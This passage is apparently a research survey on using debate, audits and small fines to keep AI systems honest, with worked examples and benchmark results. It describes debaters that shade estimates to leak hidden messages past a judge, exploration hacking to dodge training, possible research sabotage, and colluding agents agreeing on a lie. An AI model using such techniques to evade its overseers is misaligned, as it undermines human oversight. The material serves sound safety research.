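Alice also needs protection from a dishonest Bob. Suppose her claim is true and Bob calls it certainly false. He might then return to the truth gradually, making errors on the subclaims so small that Alice earns almost nothing by pointing them out.

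The protocol prevents this only if her argument is ρ-stable, meaning that errors in the subclaims, each with a probability of at most e, can change the overall answer with a probability of at most ρe. To hide an error of a given size, Bob must therefore make an error at least 1/ρ times as large on some subclaim. An honest Alice picks the subclaim on which he is furthest from the truth. The stake rises by a factor of ρ in each round, so his potential loss doesn't shrink as the debate goes on, and in the last round he can't hide the error from the judge. He always loses more from the error than he gained by lowering her initial reward.

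Suppose we conclude that a drug works if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. Bob could spread the doubt so that each supporting study had a 25 per cent chance of being wrong and the conclusion was certain to be wrong, which makes ρ equal to 4. Alice's argument about the ten ranges is less stable because it needs all ten claims to be true. A 10 per cent doubt about each can be enough to overturn it, so ρ is 10. A long mathematical proof is even less stable if every step has to be right.

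If a true claim has only unstable arguments, an honest Alice loses on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a true claim from a false one when the argument is unstable. For mathematical subclaims, they suggest instead asking the debaters for proofs that a computer can check.

### The sense in which every equilibrium is honest

Their theorem concerns *Stackelberg equilibria*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then gives the best reply to it. Alice commits first, because Bob's defence depends on how she argues. Let d be the number of rounds in which Alice breaks a claim down, and let ε be a small number. The theorem assumes that

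- on all but a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, Alice is able to answer the question and every subclaim correctly;
- on all but the same share, her argument is ρ-stable; and
- each debater's payoff is within less than ε/ρ^(d+1) of the best available.

In every such equilibrium, Alice then gives the wrong answer on less than 5ε of the questions. The proof allows 2ε for questions on which the first two assumptions fail, ε for the imperfections in Bob's estimates, and 2ε for the debaters' distance from exact equilibrium.

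With ρ = 4, three rounds and ε = 2 per cent, she is right more than 90 per cent of the time. This guarantee covers every equilibrium, but it requires both debaters to come within 0.00008 of their best payoffs when the stake in the last round is 1, so training must be able to find very small improvements.

The guarantee also differs from that of virtual implementation. In the reporters' example, the editor has at least a 99 per cent chance of getting the right verdict on each claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds only on average over the questions, so a prover who is right on 99 per cent of them could be wrong every time on the remaining 1 per cent.

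They also prove that a good enough Bob exists but don't give a way to find him, because each step in their construction requires the true answers, which nobody has. The computing power he may need rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, the bound in the theorem contains a factor of about a billion. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error.

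### A protocol with a guarantee for each question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. Bob then checks whether her argument is too sensitive to errors in those answers. If it is, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random with prescribed probabilities, and she has to defend her answer to it in the same way. At the end, a human judge checks a single answer.

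Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on some question support her view, and names 66 that do. If most don't, at most 49 support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even without knowing which ones, Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, just over a quarter, of finding a false answer. If she had named only 50, a single mistake could be enough to make her majority claim false, and his chance of finding it could be as low as 1 in 50.

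Li and colleagues measure this with *fractional block sensitivity*. A *sensitive block* is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were wrong. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the sensitivity, ρ. If there are 66 supporting papers and at least 17 answers must be wrong to change the conclusion, he gives each paper a weight of 1/17, and the sum is about 3.9. If Alice's claim is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, so Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a wrong answer when he picks subclaims in proportion to their weights. This measure is equivalent to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate.

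If the argument has d levels, each run gives Bob a probability of at least 1/ρ^d of catching a false claim. With a sensitivity (ρ) of 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64. After 293 runs, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 99 per cent. Each run needs one human judgement, whereas checking the whole argument would take 970,299 judgements if Alice splits every claim into 99 subclaims.

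Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better without some knowledge of human judgement beyond the judgements it collects. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, changing some set of answers at the bottom of the argument would reverse the conclusion, yet the checker is unlikely to ask about any of them. With m judgements, the checker's probability of accepting the claim can differ by at most m/ρ^d between the original and changed cases. A checker who always accepts true claims and catches 99 per cent of false ones therefore needs at least 64 judgements in the example. The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different.

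### One step of reasoning against a long chain

Li and colleagues describe following the protocol honestly as a dominant strategy for both debaters. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins whatever Bob does, and if Bob follows the protocol, he will almost certainly expose a false claim after enough runs, whatever Alice does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the strategy that protects Bob depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues also consider it much easier in practice to train systems towards dominant strategies than towards Stackelberg equilibria.

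This sense of "dominant" is looser than strict dominance in the 1992 mechanism. The table shows Alice's chance of surviving 293 runs in the example, assuming she has an honest argument that passes the sensitivity check.

| | Bob picks at random as prescribed | Bob only picks subclaims that Alice answers truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice answers correctly** | 100% | 100% |
| **Alice answers falsely** | at most 1% | 100% |

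A false answer does just as well as a correct one against the careless Bob on the right, so answering correctly is only weakly dominant. The careless Bob isn't strictly dominated either, because no Bob can beat an Alice who answers correctly. Deleting strictly dominated strategies therefore removes nothing from this table. Lying and carelessness are both rationalizable, since Alice might lie because she expects Bob to be careless, and Bob might be careless because he expects her to be honest.

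They are not in equilibrium, however. If there is any chance that Alice will lie, Bob does better by following the protocol, and she then does better by being honest. Alice also does strictly better by being honest if she thinks there is any chance that Bob will follow the protocol. The reporters in the 1992 mechanism need to assume much more, because they have to rely on one another through 1,251 rounds of elimination. A longer argument in the sensitive debate doesn't require Alice to reason further about Bob, but each extra level multiplies the number of runs by ρ.

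Picking at random protects Bob when he doesn't know which answer is false. If he knew, he would pick the false answer instead.

Alice's side of the guarantee depends on her having a suitable argument. If every argument she can find for a true claim is too sensitive, she loses immediately if she is honest. A lie that passes the sensitivity check still has a small chance of surviving, so in that case the rewards slightly favour lying.

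### What a correct verdict leaves free

An implementation result concerns the outcome, so what the debaters say may still differ between equilibria that all lead to the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater who wants to win but also has a hidden aim. In their example, a debater can show that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. With a hidden aim like this, the debaters' interests are no longer exactly opposed, even if their official rewards still are.

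Holland and colleagues analyse an older protocol in which one debater estimates a probability at every step of a long computation and the other can object. Honest estimates vary, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors. A debater can use that tolerance to shade every estimate slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message. In the most favourable case their theorem covers, shading by just under 0.04 percentage points changes the verdict probabilities by less than 1.4 percentage points. The leaked information grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shading, until it reaches a ceiling. With this much shading, ignoring constants, the leak becomes substantial only after several million steps.

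They argue that rewarding accurate estimates or penalizing inaccurate ones is not enough in general, because a debater may gain more from its hidden aim. Instead, they let the opponent object to a persistent drift as well as to a single bad estimate. A check over 256 steps would catch shading of 0.04 points. This gives the judge more work. But a debater who shades this much wins at most 1 time in 150, while an honest one with a true claim still wins at least 3 times in 5. They haven't shown that the same leak exists in prover-estimator debate, which uses different rewards.

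### What training has to achieve

Buhl and colleagues consider a developer who uses debate to train an AI system that does research in an offline data centre and might sabotage that research. Before relying on debate, the developer would have to establish four claims: that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, that the system is mostly honest in any such equilibrium, that it stays honest in use, and that the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

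The theorems about debate mainly support the claim about honesty in equilibrium. Even for that claim, the developer has to show that human judges don't make systematic mistakes that a debater could exploit. Alice might also use a word in different senses across subclaims, so that each looks true on its own although the argument is invalid. Buhl and colleagues say that prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this.

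The claim about training requires the debaters to reach a *global* equilibrium, in which neither could do better even with a completely different way of arguing. Debaters can stop improving without reaching one. The obstacle that most concerns Buhl and colleagues is *exploration hacking*, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it didn't want people to know about. The developer would therefore need evidence that the system isn't passing up large rewards, and nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this. One proposal is to fix Alice's strategy and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, Buhl and colleagues would count that as evidence that she hadn't been exploration hacking.

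The developer would keep training the system while it is in use, because its behaviour might otherwise drift. Since the guarantee allows some wrong answers, Buhl and colleagues assume that each one could be as harmful as possible. They therefore restrict their argument to settings where it would take many bad actions to do serious damage. They say that even in these settings the argument is not strong with current techniques.

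## Adding random checks and step penalties to a debate

A debater that only wants to win has the same preferences whether the claim is true or false. If Alice's task is to defend the claim, she wants the verdict "true" in both cases. She will choose whichever of two lotteries over the verdict makes "true" more likely, so the judge learns nothing about the facts from her choice. Abreu and Matsushima's dictator lotteries work only on agents whose preferences vary with the state, so they can't get an honest base report from her, which the chain of small fines needs as its starting point.

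No other rule would help if it gave the debaters the same game in both states, as with the editor's reporters who cared only about money. One way to make the game differ is to let the facts limit what a debater can say. In Heckett and Conitzer's example, an economist loses at once if one of his cases turns out not to support his side. The judge can also make payments depend on what she finds out for herself. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) classify reward schemes by how much the designer can measure of an AI system's action and of the state of the world, and they call rewards "futile" when she can measure neither.

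An *audit* can therefore replace the dictator lottery. The judge occasionally investigates the claim and rewards each agent according to whether its base report matches her findings.

### An illustration with fifty pieces

The numbers here are made up to show how such a scheme would work. Ann, Ben and Cara are now three AI systems that know whether a claim is true. Each would gain 1 from swinging the whole verdict its way. They report simultaneously, under these rules:

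- Each sends a base report, "true" or "false", and then 50 further reports, one for each piece. The judge draws one piece at random, and the majority on that piece decides the verdict.
- With probability 0.05, the judge also audits the claim. Her audits are right 80 per cent of the time. She pays 0.1 to each reporter whose base report matches her finding.
- To decide whether to fine Ann, the judge compares everybody's 50 reports with Ben's base report. If Ann is the first to depart from it, or ties for first, she pays 0.03. She also pays 0.0001 for every piece on which she departs. The judge uses Cara's base report in the same way for Ben, and Ann's for Cara.

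Ann's base report affects only one of her own payments, the reward for matching the audit. An honest report matches 80 per cent of the time and a false one 20 per cent, so an honest report earns her 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.003 more on average, whatever Ben and Cara do. The first round of deletion therefore removes every false base report.

The remaining rounds follow the 1992 elimination, one piece at a time. If Ben and Cara outvote Ann's lie on a piece, she gains nothing from it and loses at least 0.0001. If either of them has also lied on that piece, she avoids the fine of 0.03 by telling the truth and gives up at most her influence on one piece, which is worth 1/50, or 0.02. After 51 total rounds, only honest reports remain.

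The judge then gets the right verdict every time, even though she investigates only one claim in 20 and gets one in five of those investigations wrong. The audit changes what the reporters earn but not the verdict, so the result is exact, whereas the 1992 mechanism allows a small chance of a wrong outcome.

It matters that each reporter is judged against somebody else's base report. In the 1992 mechanism, an agent's own base report helps to set the reference, so Ann could save up to 0.035 in fines and charges by filing a false one. An audit worth 0.003 would not prevent that, so the judge would have to raise the payment for a match from 0.1 to about 1.2.

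### When the audit is usually wrong

Suppose the judge's audits are right only 40 per cent of the time. An honest base report now matches the audit less often than a false one, and lying gains 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001. The first round deletes every true base report. From then on, the fine falls on the first reporter to depart from the lie, and the next 50 rounds delete the truth from one piece after another. The only surviving play is for all three to lie throughout, so the judge would have done better to rely on her own audit.

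An average accuracy of 80 per cent doesn't rule this out. The judge might be right 90 per cent of the time on four fifths of questions and 40 per cent of the time on the rest. If the reporters can tell the two kinds apart, she gets the right verdict on every easier question and the wrong verdict on every harder one. Overall, 80 per cent of verdicts are right, the same as if she audited every question herself, but with far fewer audits. In effect, the scheme raises her accuracy on a question to 100 per cent if it is above 50 per cent and lowers it to zero if it is below.

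Errors that favour one answer are easier to handle, provided the judge knows about them. Suppose she tends to believe claims, and finds "true" in 70 per cent of audits of true claims and 60 per cent of audits of false ones. If she pays the same for matching either finding, a reporter who knows that a claim is false earns more by calling it true. If she pays twice as much for matching a finding of "false", honesty earns more whether the claim is true or false. Counting a match on "true" as 1, an honest report on a true claim earns an average of 0.7 per audit, against 0.6 for a lie. On a false claim, honesty earns 0.8 against 0.6. This works for any audit whose findings depend at all on the truth, but the judge has to know how they depend on it for that kind of question.

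Pure noise does less damage. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) considers agents who report their own competence as a number x between 0 and 1, while a test returns a noisy score s. One of its rules pays 2sx − x². This payment is linear in s, so an agent maximizing its average payment needs to consider only the average score. If that average equals the agent's true competence, the best report is the truth, however much individual scores vary. The paper also shows that applying such a rule to only some of the agents does not ensure truthful reporting. The audits in the illustration likewise have to cover all three reporters. If they left out Cara, she would have no reason to make an honest base report, which the judge uses to decide Ben's fine.

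### Two opposed debaters

With three reporters, the other two outvote a lone liar. Debate usually has only two debaters, so the judge needs a rule for pieces on which they disagree. Suppose she calls such a piece a draw, which counts as half a win for each debater. Suppose also that the claim is false, Alice wants the verdict "true", Bob is honest, and the fine and charges are as before.

If Alice is honest too, she gets nothing. If she writes "true" on all 50 pieces, she turns every piece into a draw and gets 0.5. She pays a single fine of 0.03 and charges of 0.005, which leaves her 0.465 better off. If she told the truth on piece 1 alone, she would pay the same fine for piece 2 instead, save a charge of 0.0001, and lose half a win on one piece, worth 0.01. So the lie on piece 1 survives, and the elimination stops after the base reports.

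The fine deters only liars who need each other's help. To deter a liar who can gain alone, the judge has to raise the charge on each piece above what a lone lie gains on that piece. With draws, the charge must exceed 0.01 a piece, or 0.5 in total for a debater who lies throughout, so the penalties are no longer small.

Who receives the fine also matters. Under the zero-sum rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, Alice would receive Bob's fine. But with two debaters, the judge has to compare Bob's reports with Alice's base report, so Alice could lie in her base report to make an honest Bob look like the first to depart. She would lose 0.003 from the audit and gain 0.03 from the fine.

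Bob therefore has to lose the fine without Alice gaining it. In training, the trainer can easily do this by subtracting the fine from Bob's reward. *SEDULity* (2025), a scheme for paying people to train machine-learning models and checking random stages of their work, similarly takes its penalty from a deposit the worker has put down.

But a debate in which fines are paid to no one is no longer zero-sum, so its equilibria need not all have the same value. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate also doesn't automatically carry over. It holds only if each debater's payoff is very close to the best they could get, within 0.00008 in the case worked out earlier. Extra payments that vary by less than that would not affect the guarantee, because any equilibrium of the new game would still be close enough to an equilibrium of the old one. A fine of 0.03 is 375 times that limit, so this argument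 doesn't cover it.

Several changes would limit what a lone liar can gain. The table assumes that fines leave the game and that base reports are already honest.

| What happens when the debaters disagree on a piece | Gain from lying alone on all 50 pieces | Charge needed per piece |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0.5 | more than 0.01 |
| The judge checks it and is right 80% of the time | 0.2 | more than 0.004 |
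| The judge takes the majority of seven such checks | 0.033 | more than 0.0007 |
| Both debaters lose | 0 | any |
| A third debater breaks the tie | 0 | any |

*Checking disputed pieces.* In the older protocol that Holland and colleagues analyse, if Bob objects to a step in Alice's argument, the judge examines that step and awards the whole debate to whoever is right about it. Honest debaters never need the check, but it has to be very accurate. The judge averages repeated samples of the disputed step. When the parameter for the argument's sensitivity to errors is 1, the formula requires about 20 million samples or more, each of them a human judgement if the step is itself a matter of judgement. The seven checks in the table are a far weaker standard, and they have to be independent, because seven judges with the same blind spot are no better than one.

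*Making both debaters lose.* If a disagreement is as bad for Alice as losing, she gains nothing by lying alone. If Bob lies too, she could win the piece by joining him in the lie, but the fine of 0.03 exceeds the piece's value of 0.02. All 51 rounds then work with two debaters. However, the judge must be sure that Alice doesn't prefer a failed debate to a lost one. The argument needs a charge on each piece that is larger than any such preference, so it breaks down once a failed debate is worth 0.005 more to her than a lost one. At 0.035, lying on every piece starts to benefit her even if Bob is honest.

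Adding a third debater, who can be on either side, restores the majority. If the third debater is a copy of Alice, though, the two may not act as separate agents.

With these repairs, the judge learns the answer from a concession, because in the surviving play the debater on the wrong side concedes every piece. Arguments can still help her with an audit or a disputed piece, but the payments give the debater the incentive to concede.

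### Why keep the fines small?

Abreu and Matsushima wanted small fines because people have limited money and may refuse to take part. Neither reason obviously applies to a system in training. Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards for AI agents as free and unbounded, since the trainer can increase them without paying anyone.

The trainer usually also sets the reward for winning. If the reporters in the illustration cared only about their training reward, she could stop rewarding them for the verdict. She could instead ask each for a single report, give a reward of 0.1 when an audit confirmed it, and take the majority. Honesty would then gain each reporter 0.003 on average, they would have no incentive to lie, and one round of reasoning would be enough. The 50 pieces are useful only if the agents have a stake in the verdict that the trainer can't remove, such as an aim they picked up earlier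 in training, or if she needs to reward winning so that debaters look for each other's mistakes.

Even with such a stake, she could use a large reward instead of a long chain. Suppose each reporter sends one report and can change the whole verdict, which is worth 1. An audit payment of R makes honesty worth 0.05 × 0.6 × R, so any R above 33.4 is enough. The chain achieves the same result with a payment of 0.1 and a fine of 0.03, but it takes 50 more rounds.

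Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the agents' choices unchanged, so a fine is large or small only relative to the other things an agent cares about. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) addresses this by fixing the total budget and measuring the *utility gap*, which is roughly how much reward an agent loses by lying within that budget. If the trainer has to keep rewards within a fixed range, she would have to shrink everything else to make room for a payment of 34 for passing an audit. She can shrink the prize for winning, but not an agent's hidden stake in the verdict.

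Large payments also magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose the trainer fines a reporter 34 whenever an audit contradicts it. This deters lying, but an honest reporter also pays 34 in one case out of 100, or 0.34 on average. If it can answer "I don't know" without a fine, it will do so whenever an answer is worth less than 0.34 to it, even if it knows the answer. In the illustration with 50 pieces, an honest reporter never pays a fine. The judge's errors only deprive it of a payment of 0.1 in one case out of 100, or 0.001 on average.

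That protection depends on fining departures from a base report. Suppose the judge instead audited the steps of an argument and fined the first step that failed. If she checked each of 50 steps with probability 0.05 and misjudged one in five of those she checked, an honest debater would have about a 40 per cent chance of paying a fine. With ten steps, the chance would be less than 10 per cent, so debaters would have a reason to leave out steps that the judge needed to see.

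### Paying for the audit

*Alignment as Equilibrium Design*, a post by one of the researchers behind a 2026 paper on the subject, describes a system with many of the same parts. A solver produces answers and an auditor can flag them. A flag sends both to a more resource-intensive process to settle the question, which could be a debate, and the trainer penalises whichever was wrong. With a small probability, somebody checks whether an auditor missed something. It follows the economist Gary Becker's account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment.

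An algorithm adjusts the rewards and penalties during training. *Alignment as Equilibrium Design* reports that, in coding tasks, the best version reduced the solver's confident wrong answers by roughly 32 per cent compared with the strongest main baseline. This is encouraging, but the researchers ran the evaluation themselves and call it preliminary. They tested adaptive penalties together with auditing, without small pieces or a fine for the first departure. They also assume that the process for settling disputes gives the correct answer. A commenter on the post objected that the hard part of alignment is getting good behaviour where nobody has such a process.

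An auditor that is itself an agent needs an incentive to check. *It Takes Two* (2024), which studies people paid to check computations on a blockchain, proves that the obvious payment scheme can fail to provide one. If everyone else is honest, every check returns "Success". A verifier who reports "Success" without checking gets the same payment for less effort, so honest checking can't be an equilibrium.

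This problem gets worse as the reporters behave better. In the illustration, an AI auditor would know that all the surviving base reports were true and agreed with one another, so it could copy them without investigating. The reporters' payments would then depend on what they expected the auditor to copy, and a shared lie could become stable again. To guard against this, the judge could plant some claims whose answers she already knew, or do a few audits herself. With 5 per cent of claims audited, even human investigation might be affordable.

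### One random check and one prover

*Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) shows how much a judge can learn from one random check when she questions only one agent. The judge, Arthur, has little computing power, and the agent, Merlin, has as much as he wants. In a classical interactive proof, Arthur has to catch Merlin if he cheats, since Merlin may be malicious, but a *rational proof* assumes that Merlin just wants to be paid, so Arthur only has to make sure that telling the truth earns the highest payment.

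Suppose Arthur wants to know how many of 1,000 papers support some claim. Merlin names a number, Arthur picks one paper at random and reads it, and he pays Merlin according to both. Let p be the share Merlin named. Azar and Micali use Brier's scoring rule, shifted so that the payment is never negative:

- if the paper supports the claim, Merlin gets 2p − p² − (1 − p)² + 1;
- if it doesn't, he gets 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² + 1.

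If 700 of the 1,000 papers support the claim and Merlin says so, he earns 1.58 on average. If he says 900, he earns 1.98 when Arthur picks a supporting paper and 0.38 when he doesn't, which averages 1.50. In general, reporting a share of p when the true share is q lowers Merlin's average earnings by 2(p − q)², so the truth is his unique best answer. Arthur never pays more than 2. He can't verify the answer, because reading one paper tells him hardly anything about the other 999, but he trusts it because Merlin would expect to earn less by misreporting.

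Azar and Micali prove that a single message is enough in this way for every problem in #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions something has. They contrast this with *refereed games*, an earlier idea in which two powerful experts check each other in front of a weak referee, much as in debate. A rational proof has only one expert, Merlin, so he needs no beliefs about anyone else's reasoning, and unwanted equilibria between agents don't arise.

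The weakness is that Merlin loses very little by telling some lies. He loses 0.08 by saying 900 instead of 700, but only two millionths by saying 701. In Azar and Micali's example, he counts how many ways of setting the variables in a logical formula make it true. With 20 variables there are about a million settings, and he loses about two trillionths if his count is off by one. The proof assumes that he will correct his answer for any gain, however small, and that he has no other interest in the answer. If an answer of 900 were worth 0.1 to him, he would give it, because he would lose only 0.08.

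Merlin also reports what Arthur will find, which may differ from the truth. If Arthur misreads one paper in five, he will think that a random paper supports the claim 62 per cent of the time, so Merlin's best answer is 620. If he misreads three in five, the best answer is 460. Arthur can correct for this if he knows his own error rate.

A rational proof can get the truth from an agent with no stake in the verdict, using only one small check. Abreu and Matsushima's chain of small fines can overcome a large stake, but only if something has already made the base reports honest. A judge could combine the two by using a rational proof as the audit.

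The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* suggests how this could work for questions too large for the judge to investigate. In the earlier example, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1 in 64. Bob picks subclaims at random and doesn't need to know which are true, so the judge could do a single run herself, picking the subclaims at random, and pay Alice 1 if her final answer passed.

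An honest Alice with a suitable argument would always earn the payment, while a dishonest one would earn at most 63/64 of it on average. She would lose only a little by lying, as Merlin did, but if she had less than 1/64 to gain from the verdict, lying would be strictly worse for her whatever Bob did. The first round of elimination would then remove the lie, unlike in the original protocol.

If the judge had more to gain, she could use the payment only for base reports, which don't affect the verdict, and leave the rest to the chain of pieces. She would then need three reporters, or one of the repairs for the two-reporter case. Each audit would require her to judge only one small step, so she would not need to be right about the whole claim 80 per cent of the time.

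Errors in those judgements would still cause problems. If the judge were right about 80 per cent of small steps, an honest argument would pass 80 per cent of the time and a dishonest one up to 79.06 per cent. An honest Alice would lose an average of 0.2 per audited run to the judge's mistakes, while the incentive to be honest would be less than 0.01. If a dishonest argument could lead to steps that the judge tends to accept wrongly, the incentive could even favour dishonesty.

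### What mechanism design for AI agents establishes so far

Bergemann and colleagues address a broader problem, in which the designer knows neither what an AI system wants nor what it can do. The system makes a report, such as its results on an evaluation, before it acts. It can hide an ability but can't fake one. They characterise the behaviour that rewards can support in a single agent under these conditions and give examples with two agents.

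In one example, two agents know the right value of some quantity and each chooses an action, which should equal that value. One prefers an action 1 above it and the other prefers 1 below. The designer knows that their biases are in opposite directions but not how large they are. She penalises each agent in proportion to the square of the difference between their actions. With a factor of 4.5, the only equilibrium has each agent 0.1 away from the right value, and a larger factor brings them closer to it. The penalty fails if the designer is wrong about the biases and both agents prefer an action 1 too high, because they then choose the same wrong action and incur no penalty.

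In another example, a weak monitor knows how biased a stronger system is but doesn't know the right action. The monitor chooses from a menu of reward schemes, each of which cancels a particular bias. Suppose the right action is between 0 and 1, the strong system is biased upwards by 0.3, and the monitor would like actions to be 0.1 too high, so it is tempted to choose the scheme for a bias of 0.2 instead of 0.3. To prevent this, each scheme also allows two extreme actions, say 1.6 and −0.6, with rewards that tempt the strong system only if the scheme cancels the wrong bias. If the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, the strong system chooses 1.6 in a tenth of cases. The monitor's average squared loss is then 0.030, compared with 0.010 if it chooses the right scheme.

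Bergemann and colleagues prove that choosing honestly is uniquely best for the monitor, and the right action is uniquely best for the strong system, as long as the monitor's bias is within a known limit. This takes only two steps of reasoning. But as in the example with opposite biases, the designer relies on agents that care about the truth instead of measuring it herself. These agents care because each wants its action to be a fixed distance from the right value, whereas a debater that only wants to win has no such preference.

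Their third method, *peer scoring*, can work without one. It pays each agent for how well its report predicts the other's, and makes the payment large enough to outweigh anything else the agent wants. When two debaters both know the answer, this amounts to rewarding them for matching reports, so the editor's original problem returns: the two reporters can agree on a lie.

The problem remains when the agents know different things. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, the state is 1 or 0 with equal probability. In state 1, both agents see the signal H. In state 0, one of them, chosen at random, sees L. The human wants both to take a high action in state 1 and a low one in state 0, but the agents always prefer the high action. The mechanism prescribes the high action only if both report H, and it cancels the agents' preference for it. That leaves them with these scores:

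| This agent's report | The other reports H | The other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **L** | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, honesty raises an agent's average score by 2/9 after either signal, so the human can get the right action every time. But the same scores also allow an equilibrium in which the first agent always reports H and the second always reports L, whatever they have seen. Switching would lower the first agent's score from 1/9 to −1 and the second's from 1 to 7/9. In this equilibrium, the mechanism always prescribes the low action, which is wrong half the time. The second agent prefers it because it earns 1 every time, compared with an average of two thirds when both are honest.

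Bergemann and colleagues require only that the wanted behaviour be one of the equilibria. They say full implementation could deter collusion, but leave it to future work. Auditing the second agent's report could break the bad equilibrium in this example, but the audit would have to make that agent gain more than 2/9 from honesty whenever it saw H.

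## Whether AI agents reach the strategies that survive elimination

An AI agent could reach a surviving strategy in two ways. It could reason through the rounds of elimination when it acts, as Abreu and Matsushima expected people to do. Or training could give dominated strategies lower rewards until the agent stops using them, even if it never works out why they are bad. Tests of language models in games are relevant to the first possibility, and theorems about learning algorithms are relevant to the second.

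### How many steps language models take

Most of these tests measure *level-k reasoning*. A level-0 player follows a simple default, and a player at each higher level gives the best reply to the level below. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B up to level 10. They designed games in which almost every level calls for a different action, so that a model's choice would reveal its level.

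In one game, two players each request between 50 and 70 points and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly 2 points less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and a player who requests exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player requests 70, so a level-1 player requests 68, a level-2 player requests 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

In some trials the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In others the model could only look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows how often the models chose exactly the right action, from the least accurate model to the most accurate. The past moves used for these figures contained little randomness.

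| Game | Prompt describes the opponent | Model sees only past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting points | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring of five players | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Claiming shares of a fixed sum | 49–88% | 1–3% |

The lowest figures in the middle column are all for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It computed each best reply correctly but usually computed one too few, so its answer was within one level of the right one at least 91 per cent of the time. The other three models were right in at least 71 per cent of trials in every game when they had the description.

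The best reply in the red-blue game is also to go one step further than the opponent. These results suggest that current models could find this reply if they knew when Ben would switch to red, but would often fail to predict the switch from his past choices. The tests provide less evidence about elimination, because in the request game the best reply to 50 is 70, so the chain of best replies cycles and never settles on a surviving action.

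A model also doesn't have to work through 1,251 rounds separately. The argument for piece 2 is the same as for piece 1, so a model that can follow an induction can go straight to the conclusion. But it can't learn from the induction whether its opponent will do the same.

Other evidence suggests that models go further than people. Zhang and Sarkar cite work by Kader and Lee in which models trained for reasoning went about three levels deep in guessing games, compared with fewer than two for humans. In the beauty contest, people's first guesses average about 37. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a study by Alekseenko and colleagues in which frontier models guessed about 18. The winning guess against people who average 37 would be about 25, so a model that guesses 18 has reasoned too far for its opponents.

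The guessing game is an imperfect test of the 1992 mechanism because the game's solution relies on weak dominance. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) points out that zero is a weakly dominant guess when there are only two players. A model that guesses zero in that version may therefore have taken only one step of elimination. The game is also famous, so a model may remember the answer.

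*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) provides a closer test by hiding games with three actions per player inside games with twelve. When iterated elimination could remove the nine extra actions, a fine-tuned model succeeded 95 per cent of the time on average over three training runs. When the extra actions had random payoffs, the trained models failed. This shows that a model can learn to handle games with a dominance structure, though it may have learned to recognise the extra actions without eliminating them step by step.

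### When models choose dominated actions

Models don't always carry out even the first round of elimination, which requires no beliefs about other players. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 490 Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios in *GT-HARMBENCH*. In one scenario, two rival states each decide whether to limit their autonomous weapons. Each state does better by building more weapons whatever the other does, but both do worse if both build than if both hold back. Holding back is therefore strictly dominated under the stated payoffs.

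Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative action in 98 per cent of the scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 59 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 9 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent. The high figures need not be mistakes, because a model that cares about both states, or about avoiding an arms race, has different payoffs from those in the table. But a designer who relies on strict dominance needs to know the agents' actual payoffs, and these models differ widely in how much weight they give to the ones she writes down.

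Repeated play doesn't necessarily move a model toward the strategy that the stated payoffs favor. Teo had Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters play ten rounds of a game in which four players can put tokens into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so a player always earns more by keeping a token. People typically contribute about half their tokens at first and then contribute less. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, and didn't drop even when the prompt announced the last round. But these models are small and fairly old, and Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models stopped cooperating in the last round.

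A fine that appears only in a prompt does not reduce a model's reward. If the model avoids the fine, it does so because earlier training taught it to treat such numbers as its own payoffs. A fine that the trainer subtracts from the reward directly changes the model's future behaviour, so the guarantee for debate would probably have to depend on training.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

Theorists usually study simpler learners than language models. A learner's *regret* is how much more it would have earned so far by playing the best single action in every round, against the same opposing moves. A *no-regret* algorithm makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero, whatever the other players do.

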